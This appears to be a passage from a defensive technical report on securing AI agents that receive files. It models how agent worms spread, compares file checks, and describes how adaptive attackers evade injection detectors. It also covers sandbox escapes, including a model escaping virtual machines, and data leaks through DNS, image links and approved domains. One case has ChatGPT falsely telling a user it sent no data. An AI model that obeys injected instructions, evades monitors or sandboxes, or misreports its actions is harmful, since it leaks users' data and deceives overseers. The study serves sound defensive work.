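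### How far a worm could spread

Zhang and colleagues used their results to estimate how many of 40,000 OpenClaw agents a worm would infect. In their model, each infected agent contacts *k* others per cycle, and each attempt succeeds with probability ASR, the attack success rate. Operators clean a fraction γ of the infected agents per cycle, but a cleaned agent can catch the worm again. If the worm survives, the infected share eventually settles at

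I = 1 − γc/βc

where βc = ln(1 + k·ASR) and γc = −ln(1 − γ). The logarithms turn the figures per cycle into continuous rates of infection and cleaning.

Suppose each agent has two contacts per cycle, 30% of attempts succeed and operators clean 5% of infected agents. Then:

βc = ln(1 + 2 × 0.3) = 0.470

γc = −ln(1 − 0.05) = 0.0513

I = 1 − 0.0513/0.470 = 0.89

About 89% of the agents stay infected, even though the success rate is lower than for any model in the experiment. The worm dies out only if βc is no greater than γc, which requires k·ASR to be at most γ/(1 − γ), or about 0.053. With two contacts, operators would have to reduce the attack's success rate to below about 2.6%.

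The paper's use of the symbol R₀ can make this threshold look higher than it is. In epidemiology, R₀ is the number of infections that one case causes before it recovers, and a disease dies out if R₀ is below 1. Zhang and colleagues use R₀ for k·ASR, which counts new infections in a single cycle. This value is 0.6 in the example above, so a reader might expect the worm to disappear. But with 5% cleaning, an agent stays infected for about 20 cycles on average, long enough to infect about 12 others while uninfected agents are plentiful. The paper also gives the correct test for this model, βc/γc > 1, and the ratio in the example is 9.2. The two tests agree only if operators clean half of all infected agents every cycle.

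Wang and Saxena use a different model, in which each infected agent passes the attack on once. An outbreak is possible only if k·p exceeds 1, where *k* is the number of agents that read each message and *p* is the chance that a reader both obeys it and passes it on. The probability *q* that the attack dies out is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of

q = (1 − p + pq)ᵏ

This suits a quote that each agent forwards once, while the AgentWorm model suits an instruction file that makes an agent try again every cycle.

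Wang and Saxena use a published injection rate of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to calculate a 14% chance of an outbreak if ten agents read each message, and 85% if twenty do. These are upper estimates, because an agent that obeys an injected instruction may not pass it on. A channel would need 44 readers to cross the outbreak threshold at 2.3%, the rate Gray Swan found for the best current model over 15 attempts. Better models reduce the risk a lot, but a company can cancel that gain by putting more agents in the same channel.

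The AgentWorm estimate also assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts and is equally likely to meet any other. Real networks are uneven. Suppose 95% of agents have one contact and 5% have 21, so the average is still two. The worm reaches the well-connected agents sooner, and they pass it to many more. A standard correction for random networks of this kind divides the average squared number of contacts by the average number:

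(0.95 × 1² + 0.05 × 21²)/2 = 11.5

Near the threshold, the worm spreads as if each agent had 11.5 contacts, so it could survive with a success rate of about 0.5% instead of 2.6%. Wang and Saxena note that the threshold falls towards zero in networks dominated by a few extremely connected hubs. A purchasing agent that deals with every supplier is such a hub and would be a good place to start cleaning.

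But most agents communicate mainly with others in the same company, so a worm might infect nearly all of one company's agents and rarely reach another company's. The 89% figure is therefore a poor forecast for agents in general, though it may be a reasonable warning for a closely connected group that people rarely inspect.

### Self-spreading attacks outside tests

The agent worms that Wang and Saxena compare all come from research. An agent worm may still have spread in real use, and one that travels in ordinary messages could be hard to notice.

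In September 2025, a self-spreading program, or worm, called Shai-Hulud infected hundreds of packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched for the credentials they used to publish their own packages, then used them to publish infected versions of those packages. Shai-Hulud ran as ordinary code, so it didn't depend on a language model following its instructions. An agent that installs packages for its user could install such a worm, and if the agent holds publishing credentials, the worm could use them to spread further.

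## What checks should a file pass before it is opened, and who makes them?

A company can stop many harmful files by checking them before any parser or model reads them. A2A leaves nearly all the work of building and running these checks to the developer of the receiving agent.

### What A2A asks of the receiver

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires developers to check file links for server-side request forgery (a MUST). It recommends that they limit file sizes and reject unexpected media types (each a SHOULD), but they may skip these checks for a good reason. Its security section doesn't mention malware scanning.

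The rule about links is easy to miss because it appears in the registration form for A2A's media type, which is intended for only one of the protocol's three standard ways of carrying messages. The security section lists internal address ranges that an agent should refuse when a client registers an address for notifications, but it has no such list for file links. The registration form also requires software to sanitise user-provided content to prevent injection attacks, but it doesn't specify how, or whether this includes prompt injection.

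The official software libraries don't necessarily check files. According to a2aproject's *Security Guide*, the A2A library for Microsoft's .NET platform does not parse, decompress, scan or validate them. The application's developer has to limit file sizes, restrict formats, check links and make sure that nothing runs a received file automatically. The guide also explicitly excludes protection against prompt injection from the library's goals.

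This division of work is reasonable, since a general library can't know whether a particular agent needs spreadsheets. But a developer who installs the library and adds nothing gets no file checks. The guide also calls for malware scanning only where software may execute or display a file. That is too narrow, because flaws like those in Tika and Docling take effect when a library merely parses a file.

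Other A2A security tools and advice focus on the agents themselves. Cisco's scanner (*A comprehensive security scanner for Agent-to-Agent (A2A) protocol threats*) has commands for checking Agent Cards, source code, live endpoints and registries, but not files that arrive in messages. Ghumare advises on securing cards, notifications and authorisation, but not on received files. OpenClaw's *Security audit* of an A2A plugin reports that all 49 antivirus products found the plugin's own code clean. They did not assess the files it receives, which the audit advises users to treat as untrusted.

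Proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force have a similar focus. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security Requirements for AI Agents*, cover how agents get credentials, find one another and gain access to systems in other organisations, but have no section on received files. Under a protocol proposed by Dunbar, network nodes would forward agents' messages without inspecting the contents. (The word "attachment" in that draft means an agent joining a network.)

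The US standards agency NIST asked for public comments on agent security in early 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's reply, *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) argued that fixed rules outside the model should come first, because they do not reason and so cannot be deceived, and that AI-based defences are useful supplements.

An older checklist from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security, may be more practical. It advises websites that accept uploads to allow only certain formats, verify each file's real type, limit its size, scan it for malware and rebuild documents where possible. All of these steps would help a purchasing agent, but none deals with text in a file that a model might follow as instructions.

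### Scanning by a messaging provider

Some services can check files centrally because every message passes through them. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, scans all attachments for malware and blocks some file types, according to Faughnan's *Attachment safety*. Customers can change which types it blocks, and Faughnan calls security a shared responsibility.

The Agent Messaging Protocol (AMP), a draft standard separate from A2A, makes central checking a rule. Its agents send messages through providers, much as people use email providers, and a provider must check each uploaded file before it routes the message. AMP's security chapter, *07 - Security*, is considerably stricter than A2A:

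| Check | A2A v1.0 | AMP draft 0.1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Recommended | Required |
| File matches its digest | No rule | Required |
| File is not an executable | No rule | Required |
| Format matches the declared type | Recommended | Required |
| Malware scan | No rule | Recommended |
| Injection scan of the text | No specific rule | Recommended |

After the checks, the provider gives the file one of the statuses defined in AMP's *Attachment Implementation Guide*:

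| Status | Meaning | Can the message go out? |
|---|---|---|
| `pending` | The scan has not finished | No |
| `clean` | The file passed every check | Yes |
| `basic_clean` | The file passed the required checks, without a malware or injection scan | Yes |
| `suspicious` | The text resembles a prompt injection | Yes, with a warning |
| `rejected` | The file failed a required check | No, and the provider deletes the file |

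These labels can give a recipient too much confidence. AMP recommends treating `basic_clean` like `clean`, although no antivirus program has examined the file. The guide's definition of the status field omits `basic_clean`, so software that follows it strictly might reject the message. A provider also may not change a status once it is final. If antivirus companies learn to recognise a virus on Tuesday, an infected file that passed on Monday stays `clean`, so the recipient should scan it again just before opening it.

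The sender's provider normally scans the file. The guide advises a receiving provider not to trust another provider's result, and to scan the file itself or at least mark it as external. The sending agent also copies the scan status into its message before signing it, so a recipient should rely on the separate record that its own provider attaches. AMP's designers plan to add end-to-end encryption, which would hide message contents from providers. Recipients would then have to do more of the checking themselves, as they already do under A2A.

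AMP still relies on the receiving agent to act on the result. 23blocks-OS's *Ai-maestro-plugins agent-messaging*, a set of instructions for agents that use AMP, tells them to get a person's approval before downloading a suspicious file and never to download a rejected one. A model receives these rules as text, so a persuasive message might lead it to break them. The digest check is more dependable because the download script runs it automatically.

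### Quarantine and size limits

The manufacturer's purchasing agent uses A2A, so the manufacturer has to run the checks itself. Its software should first put `quote.pdf` in quarantine, where no parser or model can read it. The software should store the file under a random name it generates and keep the supplier's filename only as a label, so that a malicious filename can't make it overwrite another file.

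If the supplier sends a link, the software should download the file once and give that copy to both the scanner and the agent. If the supplier streams an artifact, the checks have to wait until the last chunk arrives.

Quarantine fails if another program, such as a search indexer or a preview image generator, opens the file before it is scanned. These programs may process every new file in a folder. Agent Rooms returns an error to an agent that tries to read an upload still in quarantine. But its documentation describes this quarantine only for uploads, not for the small files that agents write directly into a room.

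Size limits should apply before a file reaches the agent. In Kong's *Limit A2A request body size*, a gateway (a server in front of the agent) rejects a message containing 1.1 million characters of text. Because base64 encoding makes files larger, a file of roughly 750 KB would reach a 1 MB limit on messages. A limit on requests does not cover artifacts returned in replies or files behind links. The purchasing agent receives most of its files in those two ways, so it needs separate limits for them.

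When unpacking an archive, the software should count the bytes it extracts and stop at a limit, whatever sizes the archive declares. With a limit of 200 MB, a small archive that would expand to 10 GB is stopped after 2% of its contents. The software can also limit the number of files and the depth of nested archives. An XML document can exhaust memory too when the parser expands its entities, so the parser needs limits on memory and time.

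### Digests, true types and allowlists

Next, the software compares the file's digest with the one the supplier declared, preferably in a signed message. This detects damage in transit and a swapped download, but not a file that was harmful from the start. If the digests still differ after a second download, AMP's guide advises recipients to treat the file as compromised.

The software then has to identify the file's type. Many formats begin with recognisable bytes, such as `%PDF` for a PDF and `PK` for a ZIP archive. AMP requires providers to compare these bytes with the declared type, but only with its broad category, such as `image` in `image/png`. The types for PDFs, ZIP archives and Excel workbooks all begin with `application`, so a sender could label one as another and the file would still pass. Files declared as `application/octet-stream`, a label for unspecified data, skip the comparison.

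A stricter check would identify the exact format. For an `.xlsx` file, it would look inside the ZIP archive for the components that every workbook has. A polyglot can still pass, because it is a valid file of the declared type.

AMP also has a blocklist of types that providers must refuse, including Windows programs, shell scripts and Perl scripts. It does not list JavaScript, PowerShell or Excel workbooks with macros, although providers may extend it. An allowlist of only the formats the job needs avoids such omissions. The purchasing agent might accept PDF and `.xlsx` files and refuse everything else, including the patent files and scanned books that Docling could otherwise try to open. The software should also send each file to a parser for its specific format, instead of relying on a general library to detect the format.

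The accepted formats are still complicated, and software that inspects them makes mistakes. The release notes for *SecureFileUpload.Core 3.3.1*, a library that screens uploads for dangerous features, describe a fault in which a simple text search matched part of an unrelated name in a PDF. The library then ignored the rest of the document and would have missed any dangerous features there.

Another fault made the library reject harmless PDFs from office machines and conversion tools. Its developers also turned off a rule against object streams, a standard way of packing a PDF's contents, because Word, Acrobat and popular phone scanning apps produce them. The library now unpacks and inspects the streams instead. A company may switch off the check if it rejects too many ordinary quotes.

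### Malware scans

A malware scanner compares a file with patterns from known malicious files. Many scanners also look for suspicious structures, or open the file on an isolated machine and watch what happens. Scanners work well against common malware, but they may miss a new attack until their makers have seen it. The `tasks.json` file that Google Cloud described went undetected for several days.

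An attacker can defeat scanning more simply by sending an encrypted archive with the password in the accompanying message. The scanner can't read the archive, but a helpful agent may find the password, unpack the archive and open what is inside. The safest rule is to fail any file the scanner can't read and ask the supplier to resend it without a password, since TLS already encrypts it in transit.

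Some online services run a file through dozens of scanners. They may share submitted files with security companies, which could expose a supplier's confidential prices. Looking up only the file's digest reveals much less but works only if the service has seen exactly the same file before.

The scanner also has to parse hostile files, so it needs as much isolation as any other parser. ClamAV, an open-source scanner suggested in AMP's documents, had a flaw in 2023 that could let an attacker use a malicious disk image to run code on the scanning machine.

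A malware scan is unlikely to detect the sentence about new bank details in `prices.xlsx`, because the workbook contains no malicious code and spreadsheets often contain a lot of text.

### Rebuilding the file

Content disarm and reconstruction removes risky features without first deciding whether the file is malicious. The software copies only the kinds of content it allows into a new file and leaves out everything else, such as macros, scripts, embedded files and external links. It can therefore remove an attack that no scanner recognises. Dangerzone, an open-source tool for journalists, goes further by turning each page into an image in an isolated environment and building a new PDF from the images.

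The image method also helps against hidden prompt injections, because text recognition software reads only what appears on the new pages.

But rebuilding can lose or change information that the agent needs. A rebuilt spreadsheet may lose its formulas, or a hidden sheet that holds genuine discount rates. Text recognition might read a price of €1.40 as €1.10, an error of €600 on an order for 2,000 bearings. The new file also has different bytes, so the supplier's signature and digest no longer match it. The manufacturer should check both before rebuilding the file and keep the original in quarantine as evidence.

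The rebuilding software also needs to be isolated, because it has to parse the malicious original file. Rebuilding leaves visible text unchanged, including any instruction or false account number in it.

### Scanning the text for injections

The remaining check looks for instructions aimed at a model. Many detectors of such instructions are small language models trained on ordinary text and known attacks. A detector gives each text a score, and the surrounding software blocks or flags any text that scores above a threshold.

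Text extracted from a PDF does not show whether a sentence was hidden in the original. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) compared detectors on PDFs with hidden instructions and on harmless PDFs designed to resemble them. Meta's PromptGuard detector missed many attacks when it had only the extracted text. Detectors that used only the document's structure also did badly, since harmless files can contain hidden text too.

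A hybrid detector did better, but had trouble with very small characters and with instructions hidden inside other content (steganography). The researchers recommend checking the document before it is converted to text, then checking the text. They did not test the detector against attackers who adapt to it.

Detectors also raise false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested them on the output of agents' tools. At their default settings, PIGuard and similar detectors caught many attacks but flagged a fifth of harmless outputs. PIGuard gave its maximum score of 1.00 to a harmless message confirming a new password.

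The detectors' results varied widely with the test used. PIGuard caught nearly every attack in BIPIA, a well-known collection of documents with injected instructions. Detectors built for agents missed most of the attacks in BIPIA but caught most of those in AgentDojo, a simulated office environment. The researchers warn that nobody checks whether a detector's training data overlaps with the test. A company should therefore try a detector on its own files before relying on a published score.

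Even a much better detector would produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company receives 100,000 files, of which 10 are harmful. Its detector catches 95% of harmful files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The expected alarms are:

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 real alarms

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

Only 9.5 of about 1,010 alarms are real, or 0.94%. If a person spends three minutes on each alarm, reviewing them all takes about 50 hours. If the check wrongly flagged a fifth of harmless files, it would raise about 20,000 alarms, which would take about 1,000 hours to review. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may start approving files without reading them.

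The company could raise the threshold, but the detector would then miss more attacks. The company could also reserve human review for flagged files with serious consequences, such as those that ask for a change of bank account, and let the agent read the others with fewer permissions.

### Detectors against an attacker who adapts

A 95% detection rate on a fixed test is weak evidence that a check will stop an attacker who keeps rewriting a file until it passes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against such attackers. Most of the papers that introduced those defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against fixed lists of old attacks or fairly weak automatic ones.

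One of the new attacks worked as an automatic search. A language model wrote variations of an injection, and a program tried each one and recorded how well it did, including the detector's score. The model then revised the most promising versions for the next round. An attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the attacker's task:

| Detector | How it works | Attack success rate |
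|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Trained classifier | Over 90% |
| PromptGuard | Trained classifier | Over 90% |
| Model Armor | Google's proprietary service | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Trained classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The detector MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the file. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an injected instruction. An attacker who knows this can write an instruction that applies only when the agent is not summarising, so that the call appears in only one run. Another detector, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the file's text, and treats failure as a sign of injection. Researchers bypassed Data Sentinel every time.

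Many successful attacks did not look like attacks. One presented deleting a file as a company rule for rescheduling meetings. A detector strict enough to flag such a rule would also flag many genuine office rules. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

More than 500 people also competed to break the defences, and produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors. The automatic search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of cases, while the people together succeeded in all of them.

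These attackers had advantages that a supplier might lack. Their search had access to each detector's score, and the researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they were testing whether the defences could be broken at all. They also attacked older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a current model might ignore some injections that pass the detector. But Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are available to download, so an attacker can practise on a private copy.

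AMP's design could make it even easier for an attacker to practice against the scanner. The sending agent uploads a file and sees its scan status before deciding whether to send it. The guide allows 20 uploads a minute, or 28,800 a day, and providers delete unsent files after two hours. An attacker could revise a file until it came back `clean`, and the recipient would never see the failed versions. A manufacturer that runs its own scanner can avoid this by telling the supplier only that it refused the file, without giving a score or a reason.

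Other adaptive tests have had similar results. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which attackers bypassed each of eight defences more than half the time. It argues that a detector that scores 10% better on a fixed test is usually no harder for an adaptive attacker to evade.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured how revising injections affects their success against newer models, though it tested web-browsing agents, not detectors. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks. With up to 64 attempts to revise them, the success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% against five other models. Attacks that had to change something in an application, which are closer to changing a supplier's bank details, succeeded less often against Sonnet 5 (7.90%) and GPT-5.5 (28.52%).

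A newer kind of filter removes suspicious passages and passes the rest of the document to the agent. *MINE* (2026) describes one that removes passages it judges irrelevant. Its developers attacked it by placing two injections about the document's subject at opposite ends of the text. The attack succeeded in 4.76% of cases with short documents and 23.20% with long ones, so a long contract could be riskier than a one-page price quote.

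MELON let few attacks through in the same test, but the system using it answered only 9.80% of questions about the short documents correctly, compared with 85.45% with MINE. Blocking attacks is of little use if the filter also discards the document. MINE's results are promising, but its developers also designed the attack, and an outsider might find a stronger one.

Filters have more trouble with attacks that keep the agent on its original task. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases in which the attacker interferes with one decision inside the user's task. A filter that detects and removes injections cut the success rate of attacks on the agent's goal to 2.4%, but attacks that falsified what the agent had observed still succeeded 9.5% of the time, and attacks on its understanding of the current state 12.1%. A false note about a supplier's bank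 account would probably be one of these harder cases.

Ordinary code protected secrets better than a model did in one large test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker to make more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in the application that checked each response before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The filter's job was simple because the application knew which secrets to look for, whereas no comparable list exists of all the harmful sentences a supplier might write.

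Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited part of a defence, because they are easy to add and stop some unsophisticated attacks. In A2ASecBench, for example, filtering more than halved the success rate of attacks that used internal links. A detector can reasonably flag a file for human review, but a low score is a poor reason to let an agent make payments.

### When a scanner fails

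When a scanner crashes, times out or loses its network connection, the receiving software can either hold the file until a scan succeeds or deliver it unscanned. If it holds files, a broken scanner can stop the company's purchasing. If it delivers them, an attacker can bypass the scanner by making it fail, perhaps with a file that takes too long to process.

Under AMP, an agent can't send a message while an attachment's status is `pending`. If the scan is still pending after five minutes, the sending agent must treat it as failed and upload the file again. Mallah similarly recommends that an agent's connections to tools block access when a control fails.

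*Prompt-injection scanning on every inbound* explains that Mails.ai, an email service for agents, delivers each email with a prompt-injection score from 0 to 1 and marks it as quarantined at 0.95 or above. If the scanner can't run, the email arrives with a score of 0.5 and the label `scan_unavailable`. The company advises developers to send any email that scores at least 0.5, or has no score, to a person.

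That advice is sound, but the service leaves it to developers to follow. An unscanned email scores well below 0.95, so an agent whose developer checks only for the quarantine mark will process it as usual. A developer could easily miss this because the scanner will probably be working when they test the agent.

For most files sent to agents, holding them until they are scanned is the better default. A2A tasks can already take hours, and a purchasing agent can usually wait for a quote. If the scanner fails on one file while others pass, the software should keep that file in quarantine and alert someone. If the scanner is down, the software can queue all new files and scan them once the scanner recovers. When an order can't wait, an employee can phone the supplier for the price.

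## Where should a file be opened, and what should that place be able to reach?

`quote.pdf` may pass every check and still attack the program that opens it, so the manufacturer should open it somewhere that is hard to break out of. That place should also contain little worth stealing, because code in the file can use anything within reach without breaking out.

### Four kinds of isolation

A program can't read a disk or open a network connection by itself. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, through requests known as system calls. Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel answers these requests:

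| Isolation | What it shares with the host | What an escape requires |
|---|---|---|
| Process with restricted system calls | The kernel | A kernel flaw that the permitted calls can reach, or a gap in the rules |
| Container | The kernel | A kernel flaw or a careless setting |
| User-space kernel | The hardware and a small part of the kernel | A flaw in the user-space kernel, then usually another in the host |
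| Small virtual machine | The hardware and the program that runs the virtual machine | A flaw in that program or in the host's support for virtual machines |

A restricted process is the lightest option. *Sandlock* (2026) uses features that any Linux user can turn on, and is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds. A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but all containers on a machine share one kernel. A tightly restricted process can be safer than a loosely configured container, so the order of the first two rows is only a rough guide.

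gVisor, the best-known user-space kernel, is an ordinary program that answers most system calls itself, so that few reach the real kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and makes sequential file reads 20–40% slower. Users would hardly notice, since the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

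A virtual machine has a complete kernel of its own. Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run its customers' code, keeps the surrounding program small by simulating only a few devices. According to *Tracekit Box* (2026), it starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds, fast enough to give every job a new machine. If each start takes 0.2 seconds, a manufacturer that receives 50,000 files a month would spend

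50,000 × 0.2 = 10,000 seconds

or about 2.8 hours a month on starting machines. *Sandlock* objects that containers and small virtual machines are excessive for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. That matters for an agent that runs thousands of short commands, but much less for files that arrive about once a minute.

Virtual machines can fail too. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) counts three escapes by OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber from an ordinary virtual machine, although the first crashed the host instead of giving the model control of it. The model also crashed the host when tested against Firecracker, but did not escape. It had hours to work and could run any code inside the machine. A hostile spreadsheet, by contrast, has to contain a finished attack or take over an agent that can develop one, and a short time limit makes the second much harder.

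Isolation also hides activity from a company's security software. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that business customers complained about this problem in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that works inside a virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

### A disposable parsing environment

For each file, the manufacturer's software can start a small virtual machine from a clean copy, run one parser in it and then destroy it. The limits below are examples, and a long contract might need higher ones:

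| Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| One file, which the parser can read but not change | A file that refers to other files finds nothing to copy |
| No credentials | Malicious code finds no passwords or tokens |
| No network, including name lookups | The parser can't contact internal servers or send data out |
| 30 seconds and 1 GB of memory | Endless loops and expanding XML entities stop early |
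| A temporary disk with a size limit | Archives can't fill the host's disk or overwrite its files |
| Up to 1 MB of plain text or simple JSON as output | Scripts, macros and embedded files don't reach the next program as working content |

Even two files from the same supplier should get separate machines. If the software parsed several suppliers' quotes together, a hostile quote could copy a competitor's prices into its own output.

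The output needs a simple format because a program outside the virtual machine has to read it. For `prices.xlsx`, the parser could return a list of cells, each with its sheet, position, value and whether the sheet was hidden. The receiving program should reject anything that doesn't fit this format. If the parser returned another PDF, the manufacturer would need a second PDF parser outside the virtual machine, which would recreate the original risk.

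Archives should stay inside the machine until the parser has finished with them. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists archive extraction and media file handling among the ways an attacker can get past an agent's sandbox.

In *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a similar layer for OpenClaw, which by default runs with all its user's privileges. The layer removes executable content from a document and gives the model structured text. They expect this to reduce prompt injection through complex file formats, but the design is a blueprint and they report no test of it. The sentence about new bank details is ordinary text, so it would still reach the model. An attacker who takes over the parser can also change its output, for example by reporting a hidden sheet as a visible one.

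### A separate sandbox for the model's tools

The parser needs access to only one file, but the purchasing agent's tools need to reach the purchasing system, the finance agent and suppliers. If they all share a sandbox, malicious code in a PDF gets the same access as the tools without having to influence the model. The code could also write an `AGENTS.md` file with instructions for the agent to follow in its next session. With separate sandboxes, the attacker can reach the tools only through text that influences the model. *Sandlock* lets developers connect stages with different limits, and the kernel keeps the stages separate regardless of the model's output.

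The tools still need their own sandbox, because the model might run harmful code after reading a correctly parsed file. The tools' credentials can stay outside that sandbox. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine holds only a placeholder for each password or key. A proxy, a server that makes connections on the agent's behalf, inserts the real value when a request's address exactly matches an approved one. The proxy also removes the value from any response it reads.

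In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that, among ordinary setup steps, asked it to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. The model's defences did not flag the prompt as unusual because the user had supplied it. Running Claude Code in a sandbox that contained no credentials would have prevented the theft every time.

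### Escapes from agent products

Known escapes from coding agents' sandboxes have often been simpler than kernel attacks. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes escapes from Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors released fixes, while Google downgraded the severity of two reports.

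Claude Code had a similar flaw. OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) explains that its sandbox did not properly protect a settings file if the file was missing at startup, so code inside the sandbox could create it. In OpenClaude, a separate open-source agent, the model could turn the sandbox off. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026) gives that flaw a severity of 9.3.

A sandbox also has to be switched on. Zhong, Liao and colleagues compared six coding agents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). Three had a sandbox that users had to enable, two offered to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, and one had no sandbox. Asking the user for permission is weak protection, since people approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic. An unattended purchasing agent should stop the job when its sandbox fails.

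The manufacturer could create the same weakness itself by letting the agent save files in a folder that a nightly script processes. Anything the agent writes should go through quarantine before a program outside the sandbox opens it.

### Restricting what leaves

The tools' sandbox should block every outgoing connection by default. The manufacturer can allow named destinations, such as the purchasing system and the finance agent, and send all traffic through a proxy that logs each request. The network has to block connections that bypass the proxy, or malicious code will connect directly.

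The proxy can also be faulty. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two faults, both since fixed. In the first, Claude Code treated a setting that should have blocked all traffic as permission to allow all of it. In the second, the proxy and the operating system parsed the same name differently, so the proxy approved one domain and the computer connected to another. Anthropic says that standard isolation software has been dependable across its products, and that its own proxy failed. A company can catch the first kind of fault by regularly attempting a connection that its rules forbid.

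Even a proxy that works correctly lets data through to approved services. Claude Cowork, for example, has to contact Anthropic's servers. In an attack that outsiders reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to that account, and the proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

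Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own token. It now treats putting a domain on an allowlist as granting access to every function available there. If the manufacturer allows a cloud storage company's domain, the manufacturer's agent may be able to upload files to any customer's account with that company.

Data can also leave through DNS, the system that translates names into numeric addresses. A lookup can reach a server run by the domain's owner, so code can hide data in the name it looks up, even if a firewall blocks the connection that would follow. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes such a leak from ChatGPT's code-running environment, which OpenAI had designed to have no internet access. In a demonstration, a malicious custom version of ChatGPT leaked a patient's name from an uploaded PDF,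 along with its own medical assessment. When the user asked, ChatGPT said it had not sent the data anywhere. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

BeyondTrust (2026) found the same weakness in AgentCore Code Interpreter, Amazon's service for running agents' code. Its "sandbox" mode used Firecracker virtual machines to isolate code well from the host, but the code could still send data out. A malicious CSV file could trigger the leak. The default role in Amazon's starter kit increased the risk because it could read all the customer's storage buckets and stored secrets. Amazon withdrew its first fix in November 2025 and decided in December to change the documentation instead. It fixed the leak in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings. A safer sandbox has no access to DNS and lets the proxy look up approved names.

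An agent's answer can leak data when the user's browser displays it. If the answer contains an image link, the browser may fetch the image automatically, sending out any stolen text included in the link. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data this way. Microsoft had blocked images from unapproved domains, but an approved service would fetch other addresses on request. According to Matsuoka, Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

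Researchers found a similar route in 2026. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that it passed through Microsoft's search engine, Bing, after the victim clicked a link. The Next Web lists emails, calendar entries and indexed files among the data at risk.

A document can contain the instructions for such a leak, as PromptArmor's *HuggingFace Chat Exfiltrates Data* showed with the chat service HuggingChat. PromptArmor also found that OpenAI's log viewer displayed images even when a developer's own application had blocked them. An employee investigating a suspicious answer could therefore set off the leak. The manufacturer should block outside images on every screen that shows an agent's output, including its approval page and logs. Google's Gemini already blocks them, but the security company Checkmarx points out that data can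 still escape if the user clicks a link.

The manufacturer's proxy monitors only traffic from the manufacturer's own network. Matsuoka describes an attack called ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out data from the user's inbox. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's company might have had no record of it. A manufacturer that rents its purchasing agent from an online provider therefore depends on that provider's egress controls.

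The agent also has to reply to suppliers, and any reply can contain secrets. It might follow a hidden instruction to mention the best competing offer so that the supplier can match it. The software could limit replies to an item number, a quantity, a delivery date and a short question, and hold anything else for a person to review. This would stop the agent from attaching a competitor's quote, but it could still include the competitor's price, such as "€1.38", in the short question.

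### Outgoing files and download links

A file can reveal more than the agent meant to send. If the agent builds an order from an internal workbook, a hidden sheet may still contain competing quotes. Tracked changes in a Word document could show the highest price the manufacturer was willing to pay, and metadata may include employees' names or internal folder paths.

The safest method is to create each outgoing file from a blank template and copy in only approved fields. When that isn't possible, the software should extract all the text and metadata, just as it would for an incoming file, and check them before the file leaves. It can reliably find exact copies of known passwords and keys, but an agent could disguise these by encoding them. The software should also refuse to send an encrypted archive that it can't inspect.

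If the agent sends a link instead, the link may contain an access token, as in the A2A specification's example. Anyone who copies such a link from a log or a forwarded message can usually use it. In 2023, the security company Wiz found that Microsoft researchers had published a link meant to share some AI models. Its token gave access to an entire storage account with 38 terabytes of data and wasn't due to expire until 2051.

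A link to a purchase order should give read-only access to that file and expire soon after the supplier is likely to need it. A day may be reasonable, and the supplier's agent can request a new link if it misses the deadline. For confidential files, the server should also require the supplier's own credentials, so that a copied link is useless by itself. The software can keep the link's access token away from the model by giving the model a label for the file and inserting the real link when the message is sent.

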